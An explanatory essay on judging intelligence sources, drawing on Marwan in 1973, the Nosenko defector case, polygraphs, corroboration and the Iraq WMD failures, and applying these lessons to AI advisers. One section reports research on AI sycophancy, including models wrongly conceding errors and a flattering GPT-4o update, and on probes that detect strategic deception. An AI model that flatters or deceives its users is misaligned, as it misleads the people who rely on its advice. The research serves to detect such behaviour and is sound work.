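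This mistake could have greatly affected their judgment. Suppose the devices, when running, would pick up preparations for war nine times in ten and never raise a false alarm. Someone who thought war was 20% likely, and then heard that the running devices had picked up nothing, should lower that estimate to about 2%. If the devices were off, the silence was no evidence, and the estimate should have stayed at 20%.

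Marwan's silence misled people in the same way. He had offered to warn Israel if Egypt decided to fight, and the ICGS author thinks military intelligence failed to raise the alarm partly because Marwan sent no warning in late September. But Marwan travelled often and, according to the same author, had refused a device that would have let the Mossad contact him. His silence was good evidence of peace only if he could have learned of a decision for war and passed it on.

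### The night of 5 October

Late on 4 October Marwan sent his handler an urgent request for a meeting and used a code word for war, according to Ynet's *Tales of an angel*, a report on the Mossad's own history of the affair. Zamir flew to London to meet him. That same night, Israel also learned that the Soviet Union was evacuating the families of its advisers from Egypt and Syria, and Zeira's confidence began to weaken.

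At 5 p.m. on 5 October, an Israeli duty officer received an intercepted message that the Soviets were leaving because a war on two fronts was about to begin. Rabinovich writes that Zeira told the officer not to distribute it until Zamir had reported from London. Zeira had dismissed Marwan's warnings for months, but he now held back independent evidence until he heard what Marwan had said. Elazar later said he would have mobilised at once if he had seen the message.

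Zamir met Marwan shortly before midnight. He considered reminding his readers that Marwan had twice raised false alarms, but decided not to because the other signs were now so strong. A fuller message would have given readers both the false alarms and the reasons to discount them. The Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* gives a translation of Zamir's full report. Marwan said there were "99 percent chances" that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day, leaving one percent in case Sadat changed his mind. He said the Egyptians would advance about 10 kilometres and then try to hold their ground. They would attack without their new medium-range missiles, which were not ready.

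That last detail should have ended belief in the conception. Zamir's first message reached Israel by telephone at about 3 a.m., and an aide woke Meir at 3:50. Marwan had said that the attack would come "towards evening", but by the time Zeira passed the warning to the army, this had become 6 p.m. The attack began at 2 p.m. The Agranat Commission found that the four-hour error further disrupted the deployment of troops, particularly on the canal. The government also lost time, since Meir approved full mobilisation only at 9:25 a.m.

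The army responded differently on the two fronts. On 24 September the general in charge of the north told his colleagues that the Syrian build-up left him too little warning time, and after Dayan visited the Golan two days later the army sent more tanks and artillery there, as the Agranat Commission recorded. In the south, about 450 soldiers held the canal line opposite 100,000 Egyptians. Even after the warning, the southern commander received no clear orders, and his tanks were not in their planned positions when the attack began. By Bar-Joseph's account, Zeira told the commander that morning that he still did not expect Sadat to fight a limited war.

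The Egyptians crossed the canal, but Israel kept the Golan from falling. Bar-Joseph thinks Marwan's warning almost certainly saved the Golan, because it brought reserves there in time. The earlier reinforcements must also have helped, so nobody can say how much the final few hours of warning contributed.

### Was Marwan a double agent?

Zeira lost his job after the Agranat Commission reported. In a 1993 book, he argued that Marwan had worked for Egypt all along. The ICGS paper makes the fullest case for this view. Marwan supplied authentic documents about most subjects, but he gave his dates for the attack only orally, and they kept changing. He said nothing between mid-September and 4 October, while Sadat was telling his senior officials that war was coming. His warning came too late for an orderly mobilisation, and he gave the wrong hour. On 19 October, with Israeli tanks across the canal,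 he reported that 400 Scuds were aimed at Tel Aviv. The report was untrue, and the paper's author believes it helped bring about a ceasefire.

The theory has had more respectable supporters than Zeira, whose reputation depended on it. Shlomo Gazit, who took over military intelligence after the war, called Marwan the central cog in Egypt's deception plan, in remarks that became public only after his death. Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy* (2025) quotes the remarks in its account of an investigation by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. The newspaper concluded that Marwan attended meetings from late August at which Sadat and the Syrian president chose 6 October. If so, he was probably lying when he reported a later date in September. The Mossad called the findings baseless.

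In *A Question of Loyalty* (2015), Bar-Joseph concludes that the arguments that Marwan was a double agent are groundless. He thinks Marwan gave away too much for a controlled agent, and that Marwan got the hour wrong because he didn't know Egypt and Syria had compromised on 2 p.m. He also says that Israeli intelligence bodies investigated Marwan repeatedly and found no sign of Egyptian control.

His explanation of the late warning is weaker. He says Marwan was abroad when Sadat gave the order, and worked out that war was near when an acquaintance mentioned that Egyptian airliners were flying to Libya. But according to Zamir's telegram, Marwan went to Libya on 3 October to arrange those flights. So Marwan seems to have known something important more than a day before he contacted his handler, though he may have had no safe way to make contact earlier.

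The same telegram contains the best evidence that Marwan was genuine. He suggested that Israel might still prevent the war by broadcasting that it knew of the plan, and Zamir recommended considering it. An agent protecting the surprise would have had little reason to suggest that. Marwan's warning also came early enough to mobilize the Israeli reserves, whereas a late warning can be a trick, as GARBO's was before Normandy.

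Egypt's behaviour is weak evidence of which side Marwan served. After Marwan fell to his death from a London balcony in 2007, President Hosni Mubarak praised him as a patriot, but Egypt would have been embarrassed to admit that Nasser's son-in-law was a traitor. In December 2026 Mohamed Rashad, a former deputy head of Egyptian intelligence, said that Marwan had not misled Israel about the date, as Dalia al-Zanini (2026) reported for the Egyptian news site Masrawy, but his proof was Zamir's telegram, which historians already had. On the whole the evidence favours Bar-Joseph's view, but it does not explain everything Marwan did in the autumn of 1973.

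Israeli military intelligence was wrong whether or not Marwan was genuine. If he was genuine, its analysts preferred what he had told them in 1971 to what he was telling them in 1973. If he was a double agent, they let one man's documents outweigh evidence he did not control, such as the size of the armies and the departure of the Soviet families. Officers in the navy and in the north, who saw less of the most secret material, judged from enemy movements that war was coming. Even the ICGS author, who believes military intelligence would have given an adequate warning without Marwan, does not excuse it. The Agranat Commission also blamed the lack of any rival assessment, and Israel later created a devil's-advocate office to challenge its analysts.

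People who consult an AI system can repeat both of Israel's mistakes. Suppose a system predicts in March that a rival will not move against an island until its new destroyers are ready, and defence officials plan the year's patrols accordingly. In August the system reports that the rival now wants only a lighthouse on a nearby reef, which it could take with fishing boats. Officials who recorded only "no attack before the destroyers" may treat the new answer as a minor detail. If they also recorded the assumption about the rival's aims, they can see that the reason for the March forecast no longer holds. They can question the system again at once, which the Mossad could not do with Marwan, and they should check whether the answer changed because of new facts or only because of a new model version or different wording. If the system then warns of a landing that does not happen, they should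 find out whether the rival prepared one and called it off, and weigh the false alarm against all the quiet months in which the system gave no warning.

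## Vetting a source's motives and honesty

Even a close reading of Ashraf Marwan's reports cannot settle whom he was serving. Intelligence services try to answer that question by vetting the source himself. An officer vetting the technician who reports failed missile tests would want to know whether he is the man named on his papers, whether his job lets him see test results, what he hopes to gain by talking, and whether his own country's security service is writing his reports.

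Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. Curveball, for example, whom nobody vetted before the war, had no access to a weapons programme, but as far as the CIA could tell, nobody was controlling him.

### Competence and credibility

In *Assessing the competence and credibility of human sources of intelligence evidence* (2007), David Schum and Jon Morris divided the question of whether to believe a human source into five parts. The first two concern the source's competence, and the other three concern the source's credibility.

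| Attribute | Question | How the technician could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Was he in a position to learn this? | He works in the paint shop and never sees test results |
| Understanding | Did he know what he was looking at? | He mistook a planned engine shutdown for a failure |
| Veracity | Does he believe what he is saying? | He invented the third failure to earn a bonus |
| Objectivity | Did he base his belief on evidence, or on what he hoped or expected? | He hates the project's director and assumes that every test goes wrong |
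| Observational sensitivity | Could he see or hear it well enough? | He saw a flash through fog from eight kilometres away |

In *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* (2005), Schum complains that in many intelligence accounts he has seen, analysts believe a source because he had good access. Such a source may still be lying or mistaken. In *Assessing the Believability of Evidence* (2016), Tecuci, Schum and colleagues call trusting a source for his access a basic error, and add that honesty doesn't show that a source knows anything.

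The scheme also separates two failures that people tend to call dishonesty. A liar fails on veracity, while a wishful thinker believes what he says, so he passes on veracity but fails on objectivity. A perfect lie detector would clear the wishful thinker. It would also clear an officer who believed a false war plan that his superiors had given him to pass on.

### The defector the CIA locked up

In June 1962 Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, approached the CIA in Geneva, where he was the security officer for a Soviet disarmament delegation. He offered information but said he would not defect, because he had a wife and child at home. In January 1964 he returned to Geneva and said he wanted to defect at once. He also said he had been responsible for the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had shot President Kennedy two months earlier, and that the KGB had nothing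 to do with Oswald or the killing.

The CIA already suspected that the KGB had sent Nosenko. It brought him to the United States in February, confined him in April and began a hostile interrogation. It held him without trial for more than three years, partly in a unit built for the purpose. In October 1967 a security officer, Bruce Solie, started again with friendly questioning, and a year later he concluded that Nosenko was genuine. The CIA hired Nosenko as a consultant in 1969. Its director, Richard Helms, had given a medal to Tennent Bagley, who led the case against Nosenko, for unmasking him. About four years later Helms gave Solie a medal for rehabilitating him.

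The best guide to the dispute is Richards Heuer's *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*, published in 1987 in the CIA's secret journal, Studies in Intelligence. Heuer followed the case as a CIA officer in the 1960s and later read the files, including six major studies of whether Nosenko was genuine. In 1965 he believed Nosenko was a plant, but he later changed his mind. He identified five tests that people had applied to the case and found that the two camps were mostly using different ones.

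### Why the KGB might have sent him

The first test, like a prosecutor's, is whether the source had a motive to deceive, as well as the opportunity and the means. Nosenko looked guilty by this test.

The CIA had good reason to fear that it had a Soviet agent in its ranks. The KGB had placed Kim Philby and George Blake in British intelligence and Heinz Felfe in West German intelligence, where he ran counterintelligence against the Soviet Union. Two defectors had also reported an agent inside American intelligence. One of them, Anatoliy Golitsyn, predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him. Nosenko appeared six months after Golitsyn defected and described about ten of the operations Golitsyn had reported, although the two men had worked in different parts of the KGB.

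Nosenko also explained how the KGB had caught Pyotr Popov, a CIA spy in Soviet military intelligence. He said a maid had dusted an American diplomat's clothes with a powder that sensors in the Soviet postal system could detect, which led the KGB to his letters. If that was true, Popov's arrest was not evidence of a traitor in the CIA. Officers who already believed in the traitor concluded that the KGB had sent Nosenko to protect the traitor. A genuine KGB officer who knew of no traitor would probably have struggled to convince them.

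Motive, opportunity and means establish only what could have happened. As Heuer points out, most people could cheat on their taxes, but many don't. The argument is stronger if the adversary regularly uses that kind of deception, but the evidence for this was thin here. The KGB had used double agents to advance Felfe's career, but those agents knew few secrets, so it lost little by using them. Nobody could name a goal that required the KGB to hand one of its own staff officers to the enemy.

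The overlap with Golitsyn eventually counted in Nosenko's favour. In three of the most important cases both men reported, Nosenko gave more detail, and Western services used his information to shut the operations down. He also never disparaged Golitsyn.

### 835 pages of discrepancies

In February 1967 Bagley submitted an 835-page report on the gaps and contradictions in Nosenko's story. Colleagues called it the "Thousand Pager". Nosenko had given three dates for joining the KGB and had lied about his rank. He claimed that in 1960 and 1961 he had been deputy chief of the section that worked against the American embassy in Moscow, but he did not know about some of its operations. He also said, oddly, that the KGB had never questioned Oswald, a former US Marine radar operator who wanted to live in the Soviet Union.

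This second test, which looks for anomalies and inconsistencies, is the one counterintelligence officers use most, and it also found Nosenko guilty. But many of the discrepancies had ordinary explanations:

- The notes of the 1962 meetings were full of translation errors. Nosenko had described an American sergeant as a code machine repairman. The notes called him a mechanic, and most readers assumed he worked in a garage. When Nosenko corrected this in 1964, his interrogators accused him of changing his story.
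- The Russian word he used for his job, *zamestitel*, can mean an assistant as well as a deputy who stands in for the chief. The interrogators had written their own job description for an American-style deputy and faulted him for not matching it.
- His father had been a Soviet minister, and family friends had got him into the KGB and kept him there. He lied about the date he joined because he had failed an examination in Marxism-Leninism and graduated a year late.

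Heuer argues that some discrepancies even suggested the defector was genuine. The KGB would surely have made a false defector memorise his starting date and briefed him on any embassy operation the CIA was likely to know about.

An anomaly is evidence of deception only if a deceptive source is more likely to produce it than an honest one. Suppose a genuine defector who boasts, has an embarrassing past and faces hostile questioning is as likely to contradict himself as a planted one. Each contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of one, and even several hundred of them are no evidence of deception. Most of Bagley's entries added nothing to his case, although the page count made it look strong.

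In 1969 three officers with different views of the case reviewed the evidence again. If any of them thought an anomaly was important, the other two had to address it. They ended up with 14 anomalies and voted two to one that Nosenko was genuine. The dissenter had been a main advocate of the plot theory, but became much less sure of it.

### Judging other sources by Nosenko

A litmus test checks a source's claims against something the evaluator already knows to be true. It can provide very strong evidence, but only if the evaluator is right. CIA officers treated Nosenko's guilt as known, so they also suspected anyone who supported his story or said that the CIA had no traitor. About a dozen sources failed this test.

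Yuri Loginov, a KGB officer who travelled under false identities, volunteered to work for the CIA in 1961. He reported that Nosenko's defection had disrupted the KGB's plans, and that he had seen the KGB search the country house of another suspected source. Both reports supported Nosenko, so the CIA decided that Loginov was part of the plot. It arranged for South Africa to arrest him, and two CIA officers interrogated him for more than three months, but he did not change his story. In July 1969, with the CIA's encouragement, he was included in a prisoner exchange between East and West Germany, although he begged not to go. He resisted for four hours at the exchange point before guards forced him across, and the KGB may have executed him.

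### What his information cost Moscow

Solie judged Nosenko mainly by the secrets Nosenko had revealed. Nosenko supplied leads on some 238 Americans and 200 other foreigners the KGB had taken an interest in, and the FBI opened at least nine new cases as a result of Solie's questioning. Golitsyn had said only that there were microphones in the American embassy in Moscow, but Nosenko said which offices they were in, and workmen who tore out the walls found 52, 47 of them still working. Solie concluded that the KGB would never have given up so much to plant a false defector.

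Heuer calls this test cost accounting and thinks it gave the right answer about Nosenko. If the adversary would have had to sacrifice a great deal to plant a source, that suggests the source is genuine, but a source who reveals little may be honest and simply know little. The test also depends on a guess about how much the adversary is willing to sacrifice. The British gave the Germans a good deal of true information through GARBO because they wanted something more valuable in return.

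Bagley's side agreed that the value of Nosenko's information mattered but judged it by a test he could not pass. They reasoned that the KGB lost nothing by mentioning an operation another defector had already reported, and they called anything nobody else had reported unconfirmed. In March 1964, officers wrote that his other intelligence was practically worthless. According to a CIA memorandum that disputes this, they had not consulted any of the three people in the clandestine service who were qualified to judge it.

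The argument that a deception would have required Moscow to give up too much was strongest when all the suspected sources were considered together. One senior counterintelligence officer began to doubt that there was a plot when he learned that an East European officer had been giving the CIA important military documents for years. The KGB might sacrifice a few spies to protect a traitor in the CIA, but it was much harder to believe that Moscow would give away its alliance's military secrets as well.

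### Predictions nobody wrote down

The fifth test treats deception as a scientific hypothesis and uses it to make predictions. Nobody applied it openly to Nosenko, but the plot theory implied three predictions. His interrogators had complete control over him, so he might have been expected to confess, but he admitted only a few self-serving lies. Investigators should have been able to find the traitor, but the search found none at the level the theory required. Nosenko's leads should have led to agents the KGB no longer needed, but several of them exposed valuable Soviet agents.

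None of these failures was decisive, but together they should have changed minds. Suppose an officer began with odds of 9 to 1 that Nosenko was a plant, and thought each prediction had an even chance of coming true if he was a plant and no chance if he was genuine. Each failure would then halve the odds, and three independent failures would bring them down to roughly even.

Predictions help most when people write them down beforehand, because failures are then harder to explain away. The method works only if the case is still developing and the analysts are willing to find out that they are wrong. Heuer's own doubts began when predictions based on the plot theory failed one after another.

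### Bagley's case

Bagley never accepted the verdict. In 1981 he sent the CIA's new director a long study arguing that Nosenko was a plant, and the officer who investigated its claims rejected them point by point. Bagley made the case again in his book *Spy Wars* (2007). One of his better arguments concerns a KGB travel document that Nosenko brought to Geneva in 1964. It gave his rank as lieutenant colonel, but he later admitted he had been only a captain. He should also have handed it in weeks earlier under KGB rules.

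Boasting explains why Nosenko would inflate his rank to the CIA, but not why an official KGB document would do the same. A forged document fits a planted agent better than a genuine defector, so this discrepancy is stronger evidence than most of what the 835 pages contain. A clerk's mistake or a favour to a minister's son could also explain the document. Nosenko's story about Oswald remains unexplained. John Hart, a retired CIA officer who defended Nosenko before Congress in 1978, called that part of the story "incredible" and suggested ignoring it.

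These puzzles leave some room for doubt about Nosenko, but they are much weaker evidence for the wider plot. Many KGB officers would have had to know about that plot, yet none of the defectors and agents who came to the CIA over the following two decades reported it.

### What suspicion cost

Hart also wrote the CIA's 1976 study of the affair. He called the theory the "Monster Plot" and found that it had destroyed the normal way of checking reports. Analysts usually ask whether an independent source confirms a claim. If Moscow might be directing every source, no source can be treated as independent, and confirmation becomes a reason for suspicion.

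Nosenko urged the CIA to recruit two old friends, the Soviet diplomats Vladimir Suslov in New York and Vasiliy Vakhrushev in Paris. Other sources confirmed that both might be open to an approach. Bagley's division treated this confirmation as a sign that the KGB was offering them as bait. The CIA made some attempts to follow up the leads, but Hart could not establish how serious they were.

Hart found that almost all of the CIA's best sources in the Soviet bloc before 1970 had volunteered. A service that depends on volunteers loses a lot by turning them away. Oleg Penkovsky, who became one of the CIA's most valuable spies, found it so hard to get American officials to listen that he wrote to the Queen and President Eisenhower. Hart said nobody knows how many others the CIA might have gained if it had been more welcoming.

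Hart also found that the CIA had no written criteria for deciding whether a Soviet defector was genuine, which helps to explain how two groups of capable officers could study the same man and reach opposite conclusions. But Hart was hardly neutral. He was scathing about those who believed in the plot, and Heuer notes that he did not really answer their arguments.

The political scientist H. Bradford Westerfield, who reprinted Heuer's article in 1995, thought that clearing Nosenko helped to discredit the CIA's most suspicious officers for good. He also thought it contributed to years of reluctance to suspect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who really was working for Moscow.

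### Moscow's doubts and Cuba's doubles

Moscow had earlier made a similar mistake about its own best spies. The Cambridge Five, Philby among them, were Britons who had become Soviet agents in the 1930s and held sensitive government posts during the Second World War. *The Mitrokhin Archive* (1999), by Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin, describes the mistake, drawing on notes that Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, smuggled out of Russia. Soviet officers could not believe that British intelligence would employ men with communist pasts, or accept Philby's report that it was running no agents in Moscow. In October 1943 they told their London station that all five were double agents, and sent a surveillance team to catch them meeting their supposed British controllers.

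There were no controllers. Like the believers in the Monster Plot, the Soviet officers had assumed a conspiracy existed and then distrusted anyone who did not report it. They changed their minds in 1944, after other sources confirmed documents Philby had supplied.

The CIA made the opposite mistake in Cuba. In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected and revealed that dozens of Cubans whom the CIA had recruited were really working for Havana. Some of them had passed polygraph tests. Brian Latell, a former CIA analyst of Cuba, tells the story in *Castro's Secrets* (2012). Cuba had begun running double agents well before the CIA cleared Nosenko, so the failure can't simply be blamed on a reaction against that affair.

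Bad experiences with deception do not reliably make people better at spotting it. In November 1977, four years after Egypt's surprise attack, Anwar Sadat announced that he would visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged that he was most likely covering preparations for another war, but he came to make peace. Vigilance can backfire because, as Heuer's 1981 paper explains, an analyst who becomes more sceptical of all the evidence has to rely more on what she already believes, and she will most readily dismiss the reports that contradict it.

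### The polygraph

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. Lying can change all of these, but so can a truthful person's fear of not being believed. Nosenko's first interrogators used the machine to put pressure on him, which made the results worthless as a test of honesty. He passed a proper examination in 1968.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of the US National Research Council imagined a government employer that tests 10,000 people, ten of whom are spies. It assumed a more accurate test than it thought screening could achieve in practice, and set the threshold to catch eight of the ten:

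| | Fail the test | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Spies | 8 | 2 |
| Other employees | 1,598 | 8,392 |

A spy is five times as likely as an innocent employee to fail the test, but spies are so rare that only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The employer can raise the threshold for failing someone, so that only about 40 people fail. Two of them will be spies, but the other eight spies will pass.

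A failed test would mean much more for someone already under serious suspicion. If other evidence put the chance that a man was a spy at 50%, failing the first version of the test would raise it to 83%. The polygraph is therefore a poor way to search a large workforce for a few spies, though it is somewhat more useful for adding evidence to an existing case.

### Training in place of motive

For an AI system, the closest thing to a motive is what its developers rewarded during training. Researchers have measured one resulting bias, sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

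In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had users question answers that AI assistants had given. One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. The researchers also found that, in human ratings of the kind developers use in training, agreement with the user's views was among the features that best predicted which of two answers people would prefer.

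A change of answer is sometimes a correction. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues pressed three leading models to reconsider their answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in 15%. An evaluator who counted every change as flattery would have greatly overstated the harm.

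In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it made the model absurdly flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Investigators rarely get such direct evidence of a spy's motives. But only the company had the training records, so a government that relies on an AI adviser has to vet the developer too. Providers have since replaced all these models.

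### Looking for lies inside a model

Researchers can also look for dishonesty in a model's internal activity. As a language model produces each word, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers record these activations while the model gives answers they know to be honest or deceptive, and fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, to distinguish the two. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the answer as deceptive if the total is above a threshold.

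In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained probes on simple examples, then tried them on more realistic ones, such as a model hiding insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

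Suppose, as in the polygraph example, that a system gives 10,000 answers, ten of them deceptive. The probe would flag nine or ten of those and about 100 honest ones, so roughly one flag in eleven would be correct, compared with one in 200 for the polygraph. That is much better, but it may not be enough. People could review about 110 flagged answers by hand, but for claims they couldn't check, they would be left with a long list of suspicions, most of them unfounded.

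These error rates may not hold for other kinds of lie. For *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kretschmar and colleagues collected 72,863 honest and dishonest answers from four open models and tested three detection methods. All three systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially those that a reader could not have recognised from the conversation alone, which are the lies that matter most in superhuman advice.

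Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that an answer is deceptive, and the probe does not flag it. If the probe misses 5% of such lies, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If it misses half of them, the chance falls only to about 5%. The user cannot tell how often the probe misses without examples of the kind of lie she fears. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't have enough of these examples, because it is hard to establish that a model is lying rather than confused or playing a role.

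Even a perfect probe would test only what Schum and Morris call veracity. It would not detect a false belief that the system sincerely holds, whether the belief came from a flaw in its training or from false documents that someone planted where the system would read them.

### The five tests on an AI adviser

The motive test still applies to AI systems, and evaluators can take it further than the CIA could. They can ask what the developers rewarded and what the developers stand to gain from particular answers, then measure whether the system's answers lean that way. Almost any system could have learned to please or mislead, so without that measurement evaluators have only the kind of argument that condemned Nosenko.

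Looking for anomalies is a poor way to detect deceit in an AI, because evaluators know even less about what is normal for an AI than the CIA knew about what was normal for the KGB. An honest system may solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one. If it knows more than its evaluators, its best answers may look the strangest to them. An inconsistency is therefore a good reason to ask more questions, but it is seldom evidence of deceit.

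A litmus test is useful only where evaluators have answers they are sure of, such as theorems that a computer has checked. Elsewhere, evaluators may use another AI system as the standard, but if they are wrong about that system, they will reject honest systems for disagreeing with it, as the CIA rejected Loginov.

Judging a source by what its own side loses when it reveals information is almost useless for AI systems. Nosenko's information was persuasive because the KGB lost agents and microphones when he revealed it. An AI system and its developers usually lose nothing when it gives a correct answer, so even a thousand correct answers would not be evidence of honesty under this test. The test still helps a little when an answer hurts someone with influence over the system, for example if the system advises a government to cancel its contract with the developer.

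The predictive test gains the most, because evaluators can run it whenever they like. Suppose the minister wants to send the ships, and her AI adviser says the rival will back down in the strait. She suspects it is telling her what she wants to hear. Her staff can write down what they expect to see if she is right, then put the question in 200 fresh sessions. In half, the user favours sending the ships, and in the other half, keeping them in port. If the system predicts in 85 of the first hundred sessions and 40 of the second that the rival will back down, it is adjusting its forecast to the user. If the figures are 62 and 60, flattery of this kind is probably not the explanation. A system that favoured force whoever was asking would also produce similar figures for both groups, so her staff would need a separate prediction to test for that.

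## When agreement between sources counts

The minister who wants to send ships into the strait can have her staff question her AI adviser repeatedly to find out whether it flatters her. To check its forecast, they might look for a second source that agrees. NATO gives its best number grade, a 1, only to information that another source confirms. Two weak reports that agree can be strong evidence, but only if their sources would not have made the same mistake.

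### Two bad memories and one number

In *From Unreliable Sources*, Aviezer Tucker imagines an analyst who needs a seven-digit code. One source can't remember it, so she asks him to blurt out the first seven digits that come to mind. He does, but warns her that they could be anything. A second source, who has had no contact with the first, can't remember the code either and blurts out the same seven digits. Two random guesses would have only a one in ten million chance of matching.

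Tucker says that a single source can only transmit information, and that information is never more reliable than the source. Two independent sources who agree can generate knowledge that neither had. Suppose each has a 1% chance of recalling a code and otherwise guesses at random. Both recall it once in 10,000 tries, while two guesses match by luck only about once in ten million. A match is therefore about a thousand times as likely to come from memory as from luck, so the code they agree on is 99.9% likely to be right.

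The effect grows with the number of possible wrong answers. If the same two sources answered a yes-or-no question, each would be right 50.5% of the time, and when they agreed they would be right only 51% of the time. So two spies who name the same bridge and the same hour support each other far more than two who both say an attack is coming.

Tucker adds that the analyst must rule out other reasons for the match, such as both sources giving a familiar number that belongs to a taxi firm. She could check for this in a phone book. If each source had a 5% chance of blurting out the taxi firm's number, a match would be 25 times as likely to come from that as from memory.

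### What a second report adds

Most claims are less specific than a code. In the earlier example, one report raised the chance that missiles had moved to a border from 10% to 31%. Its source reports 80% of real moves and, when there has been no move, wrongly reports one 20% of the time.

Suppose a second source of the same quality, who has no connection with the first, also reports a move. In 1,000 such situations, the missiles will have moved in 100, and both sources will report it in 64 of those. Both will raise a false alarm in 36 of the other 900. So 64 of the 100 double reports are true, which makes the probability that the missiles moved 64%. A third independent report would raise it to 88%. But if the second source copied the first, he would have said the same thing whether or not the missiles had moved, and the probability stays at 31%.

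Many real cases lie in between. If there is a 50% chance that the second source is repeating the first, he will agree 90% of the time when the missiles have moved and 60% of the time when they have not. His report then multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of four, and the probability rises to only 40%. Even a 10% chance of copying lowers the final probability from 64% to 57%.

Tucker defines sources as independent when no information flows between them. That definition is too narrow, because sources who have never communicated can still be fooled by the same trick. Suppose that when the missiles have not moved, there is a 5% chance that the enemy has set out decoys good enough to fool every observer. Then, however many witnesses agree, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20, nor the probability that the missiles have moved 69%.

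An analyst who insists on two independent reports will accept 4% of false claims instead of 20%, but also only 64% of true ones instead of 80%. Her d′, which measures how well she tells true from false, rises from 1.7 to 2.1, so she has done more than raise her threshold. But the rule is most likely to exclude true reports from the best-placed sources, such as Ashraf Marwan, whose reports hardly anyone else could have confirmed.

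### Does agreement make the sources more trustworthy?

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann allow an analyst to infer how reliable her sources are from how well they agree. The philosopher Erik Olsson rejects this, and Tucker sides with him. Tucker argues that one source's reliability does not depend on another's, so an analyst who rates both as more reliable because they agree is committing a fallacy. Adversaries exploit this fallacy by sending the same falsehood through many channels, so that each channel makes the others look reliable.

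Tucker's own example counts against him. Before the two numbers matched, the analyst gave each source a 1% chance of remembering the code. Afterwards she should be almost certain that both remembered it. Two people who were guessing would almost certainly have given different numbers, so the match was evidence about the sources' memories, even though it didn't improve them.

The inference from agreement fails when unreliable sources would agree anyway. GARBO's 27 sub-agents supported one another because he and his case officer had invented them all. So an analyst has to ask what her sources would have said if they were unreliable. Bovens and Hartmann's approach suits sources who might be guessing, while Tucker's warning applies to sources who might be working together. She also has to avoid counting the agreement twice. If she raises a source's grade because his report matched another, she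 should apply the new grade to his next report and not use it to reweigh the two that matched.

### One report by several routes

In circular reporting, an analyst mistakes copies of one report for separate sources. Suppose an intelligence service shares the first missile report with an ally. The ally rewrites it to disguise the source and passes it to a third country, where an official mentions it to a journalist. The analyst who had the original now also has the ally's version and a newspaper article. If she counts these as three independent sources, she will put the probability at 88% when it should be 31%.

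Nobody in this chain has lied. Each service disguised the source to protect him, which removed the details that would have shown that the reports were copies. The analyst's best defence is to trace every report to the person who first saw or heard something. If she can't, she has to estimate how likely copying is. Treating all three as one report protects her against circular reporting, but if they were independent, she would lose most of her evidence.

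Analysts can also create agreement by choosing whom to believe. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how American analysts and collectors assumed that human sources who denied Iraq had banned weapons were lying or ignorant, and valued those who reported weapons. Suppose there are ten independent sources as good as the ones in the missile example, and two report weapons while eight deny them. Together they should cut the odds that the weapons exist by a factor of about 4,000. An analyst who dismisses the eight is left with two sources who agree, and multiplies the odds by 16 instead.

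### Assessments built on assessments

The same committee also criticised layering, which means building one judgment on another. The WMD Commission found the same practice a year later. The committee accepted that layering can be legitimate and useful if analysts carry the doubts about each judgment over to the next, but in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq they often did not.

In the clearest example, analysts treated the presence of a certain type of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. From this they concluded that Iraq had resumed production and held as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it added over the preceding year. Paul Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, points out that such trucks could also have been there for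 fire control.

If each of the three steps had a 70% chance of being right given that the one before it was right, there was a 34% chance that all three were right. If any step was wrong, Iraq could still have been making chemical weapons, but the trucks would have been no reason to think so. A reader who sees only the last step, marked "probably", can't work this out, and one who sees all three may mistake them for separate pieces of evidence, although they all rest on the trucks.

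Doubts also disappeared when officials rewrote documents for new readers. The State Department's intelligence bureau called reports that Iraq was seeking African uranium "highly dubious", but Kerr notes that some later papers left this dissent out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the public version of the October estimate presented hedged judgments as fact.

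### The 45-minute claim

On 9 September 2002 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, wrote that Iraqi troops might be able to fire chemical and biological weapons at 20 to 45 minutes' notice. Later that month the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. In it, Prime Minister Tony Blair said that Iraq could deploy some of its banned weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The news media reported the claim widely.

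The information came from the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6). SIS considered its source established and reliable, and other evidence had supported his reports on other subjects. But this time he was quoting a new sub-source, and SIS had warned its readers that the man had links to Iraqi opposition groups. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, a chapter of the Iraq Inquiry's report, SIS did not meet the sub-source until 2004, and what it learned then cast doubt on his reliability.

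The main source's good record was evidence that he accurately passed on what others told him. It was much weaker evidence that this sub-source was telling the truth, since the main source could pass on a false report just as accurately. The earlier corroboration did not help either, because it concerned different subjects.

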